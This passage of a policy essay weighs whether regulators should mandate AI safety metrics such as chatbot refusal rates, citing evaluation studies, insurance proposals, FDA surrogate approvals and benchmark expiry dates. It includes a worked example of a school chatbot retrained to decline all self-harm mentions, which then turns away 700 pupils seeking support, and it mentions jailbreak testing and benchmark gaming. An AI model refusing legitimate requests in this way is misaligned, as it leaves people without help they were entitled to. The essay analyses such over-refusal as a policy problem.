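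*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a NIST pilot of seven AI applications in which expert annotators and the people who had used the applications often disagreed about whether an application had broken its rules. On one application, users rated a type of risk at 5.0 out of 10 and the annotators at 3.6. On another, the annotators gave 3.5 and the testers 2.2. The pilot did not study refusal rates, so data on grader agreement are still missing for that metric. A regulator could get the data cheaply by sending one chatbot to five laboratories and rewriting the grading instructions until the scores agreed.

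The most serious gap is in the evidence linking a metric to harm. Suppose 1,000 pupils write to a school chatbot about hurting themselves. Fifty want instructions, and 950 want someone to talk to. The chatbot refuses 45 of the 50 and answers the other 950 supportively. Its developer then trains it to decline anything that mentions self-harm. It now refuses all 50, but it also turns away 700 of the others. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rises from 90% to 100%. Five fewer pupils get instructions, but if one supportive answer in 50 leads a pupil to seek help, 14 fewer pupils seek it. As in CAST, the change improves the measure but causes harm in another way.

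People can also take a refused request elsewhere. Ho and colleagues cite a RAND study in which a language model's help made plans for biological attacks no more viable than internet access alone did. If that were still true, refusing such requests would prevent little harm. The study dates from 2023 and provides almost no evidence about current models, but regulators need the kind of comparison it made, between people with and without the model's help.

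The evidence on general capability is more encouraging. In CAISI's jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers far more often than American ones. General capability is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, so testing refusal under attack probably adds information that capability scores don't. A bank of plainly worded requests may add much less, because if every chatbot refuses between 97% and 99% of them, the score can't separate careful developers from careless ones. Evidence for one bank also doesn't carry over to another, since Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks often ranked models differently.

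Developers can game a fixed bank of questions if they can see it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that a static test of jailbreak resistance "inevitably loses its signal", because developers train their models to pass it and attackers find new methods. They think all metrics lose their value this way under enough pressure. That seems too strong for crash ratings, which have stayed useful with occasional revision, but it fits a list of questions that a model can memorise. Secret or fresh questions would help, though the bank would then no longer be fixed.

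Finally, there is little evidence about benefits and drawbacks. The test is cheap to run, but a chatbot that refuses reasonable requests is less useful, and engineers who work on the score have less time for other work. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a contractor's report for NIST, notes that there is no formal or shared method for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. A regulator therefore can't look up whether a similar rule has worked.

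On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably require developers to publish a chatbot's refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests once laboratories agree on the grading, but setting a pass mark would be premature.

### Where evidence about outcomes could come from

Lane proposes evaluating AI standards the way economists evaluate social programmes. The evaluator sets out the steps by which a standard is supposed to work, which are the experts' time, the published text, its adoption and the final goal, and collects data at each one. Counting published standards is not enough, because a standard has no effect if nobody adopts it.

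The evaluator also has to estimate what would have happened without the mandate. Suppose serious incidents fall from 10 to 6 per million users under a mandated metric, and from 10 to 7 under a flexible rule over the same period. The mandate's advantage over the flexible rule is then only one incident per million users. Lane points out that the right comparison may be another standard rather than no standard, and a regulator would test the sixth item on the list by making that comparison. Because most standards are voluntary, the companies that adopt them may have been more careful to begin with, so the evaluator should compare changes in incident rates over time instead of the rates themselves.

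Economists have used these methods widely, but Lane says nobody has applied them to AI standards or to standards in general. Sometimes there will be too few cases or too many other changes for a full evaluation. Results may also come slowly. In agricultural research, which Lane uses for comparison, returns most often took 11 to 20 years. An AI metric would be obsolete long before then, so evaluators would have to rely on earlier signs.

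The comparison also needs data on harm, which are scarce. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three NIST workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than 10 federal agencies. It describes the methods for monitoring AI after release, and even the terminology, as "nascent". Companies share too little information about incidents, and basic questions remain open, such as who should monitor a system and how often. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. No one can check whether a metric is a good substitute for the real outcome until someone has measured that outcome for a while.

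Even excellent monitoring can't show whether a mandated metric reduces very rare harms. Suppose a harm affects 20 in every million users a year, and the metric would cut this to 15. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 11 million users in each of two groups, and a large chatbot company could manage that. For a harm 200 times rarer, with the same proportional reduction, the trial needs about 2.2 billion users in each group, or more than half the world's population in total. Mandating a metric for such harms therefore has to be justified by indirect evidence, such as experiments on how much a model helps people plan an attack.

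Ho and colleagues at Stanford argue that American public law already supplies much of the authority needed to evaluate the government's own AI. A 1993 law requires federal agencies to set goals and measure results, the Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan evaluations, and procurement rules let them test products before buying. They stress that benchmarks, adversarial testing, impact assessments and audits don't measure causal effects, because these methods have no control group.

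Colorado's labour department took part in a randomised trial of a generative AI tool for staff who process benefits. Reviewers liked the tool, and its results looked better than past records, but it did not save time compared with the control group. An agency that relied on staff feedback and a before-and-after comparison could easily have concluded that the tool was worth buying.

Agencies have done much less than these laws call for. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, and its evaluation plan for 2025 mentions none of them. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. The 1993 law also gave agencies a reason to set goals they could easily meet. For example, the Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days in 2023, took 218, and set its 2025 goal at 215. Rules that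 let AI developers set their own thresholds carry the same risk. The American duties apply to government agencies, so private developers would need a separate obligation.

Insurers might produce evidence for commercial reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers use evaluation scores to help price insurance for AI agents, because claims data go out of date as the technology changes, and that they pool incident reports in a shared database. An insurer that gives discounts for high scores loses money if high scorers cause as many claims as low scorers, so it has a reason to check whether the scores predict claims. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and several other contributors work for insurers. Claims data would also miss harms that nobody claims for, such as bad advice to a teenager who never tells anyone.

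### Who has to prove what?

Much of this evidence is missing, so regulators have to decide what to do until it exists. In 2024, and again in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding of the risks and of what reduces them. That suggests regulators should not set a pass mark for a prescribed metric until studies show that the metric works. Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to act in the meantime to speed up the production of evidence, for example by making developers more transparent.

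Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high bar for evidence tends to favour inaction, because companies control much of the relevant data and some harms are hard to measure. They point out that the tobacco industry spent decades calling for more research in order to delay regulation. They would begin with rules that generate evidence, such as incident reporting and independent assessments.

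Both groups want policies that produce evidence, so they agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ mainly on what the default should be until that evidence exists. A simple calculation helps show what the choice of default depends on. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a metric works. If it works, a pass mark prevents 100 serious harms a year. If it doesn't, the pass mark causes the equivalent of 30 a year by diverting effort from better safety work. A one-year study would show whether the metric works.

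| Policy | Expected harms prevented in year 1 | Expected harms prevented in years 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark for everyone, never revisited | 22 | 88 | 110 |
| No pass mark until the study ends | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Pass mark for half the market during the study | 11 | 160 | 171 |

With these numbers, waiting is better than a permanent rule, and a trial on half the market is better than waiting. But if the study took longer than about two and a quarter years, an immediate pass mark would be better than waiting. Casper and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for rare or slow harms, where a study may never finish. It does not justify every mandate, because if the chance that the metric works were 20% instead of 40%, the immediate pass mark would do more harm than good on average.

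Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, add that immature measurement can become an argument for delaying regulation. They read Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, this way because he said the science of testing AI was "in its infancy". That reading seems a little unfair, as Amodei was also asking for public money to make a testing regime work. But companies do benefit when regulators wait for a science that those companies largely control.

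Abdu and Jacobs mainly argue that AI standards should come before evaluations and be set through procedures that represent the public interest. In other technical fields, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and evaluations then check whether products meet it. In AI, companies and researchers release evaluations first, and policymakers treat these as if the agreement had already taken place. Because there is little consensus on which evaluation suits which purpose, developers can choose the ones that favour them. Abdu and Jacobs accept that industry has also dominated the writing of standards, so a formal committee does not guarantee that the public interest is represented. But a regulator that simply mandated a popular benchmark would skip the discussion of what the benchmark ought to measure.

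### Reporting, pilots and expiry dates

Regulators can also choose rules that produce the evidence they lack. The mildest would require developers to report results without setting a pass mark. If developers had to publish both a score and their rate of serious incidents, researchers could check whether systems became less harmful as their scores rose. New York's experience suggests that such a rule needs clear coverage and a central register, because otherwise bad results tend not to become public.

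A pilot gives stronger evidence. A regulator could randomly choose which companies must meet a pass mark this year and which next year, then compare the two groups. This would suit hiring tools or melanoma apps if enough companies sold them. It would work badly for the most advanced general-purpose models because only a handful of developers make them. Even so, one developer could compare versions of its own chatbot by randomly assigning users to them.

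Drug regulators can also accept a surrogate provisionally. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve drugs for serious illnesses based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, on condition that the company then tests the real outcome. In 2008 it approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because the drug delayed tumour growth. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011. Some companies have been slow to run the follow-up trials, so since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a trial be under way before approval. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to adopt a provisional metric until a study of its effects had funding and a start date.

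Gasser and colleagues would give every major evaluation framework an expiry date. The benchmark would become invalid unless independent reviewers confirmed that it still tracked what it was supposed to measure. They suggest watching for four warning signs:

- scores that suddenly reach the ceiling
- shrinking differences between the best systems
- scores that improve while real outcomes do not
- test questions that turn up in training data.

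Reviewers of the refusal rate could compare each chatbot's score on the official bank of requests with its score on new ones, as an independent laboratory could do for China's pass marks. They would also need to check that higher scores were still associated with fewer incidents.

Expiry dates remove some of the legal certainty companies want from standards, and opponents of a rule could make it lapse by underfunding its review. A sensible fallback would be to turn an expired pass mark into a reporting duty, so that the public still got the data while the regulator looked for something better.

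Gasser and colleagues would go further and replace fixed targets with regular reviews by engineers, independent researchers and affected users. Reviewers can notice harms that no metric covers, but reviews are expensive and harder to enforce than a number. Gasser and colleagues also warn that monitoring after release can become less reliable over time, as any measure can. If a metric's renewal depended on companies' own incident counts, companies would have a reason to report fewer incidents to keep a metric they liked and more to end one they disliked. The reviewers would therefore need their own random sample of real conversations.
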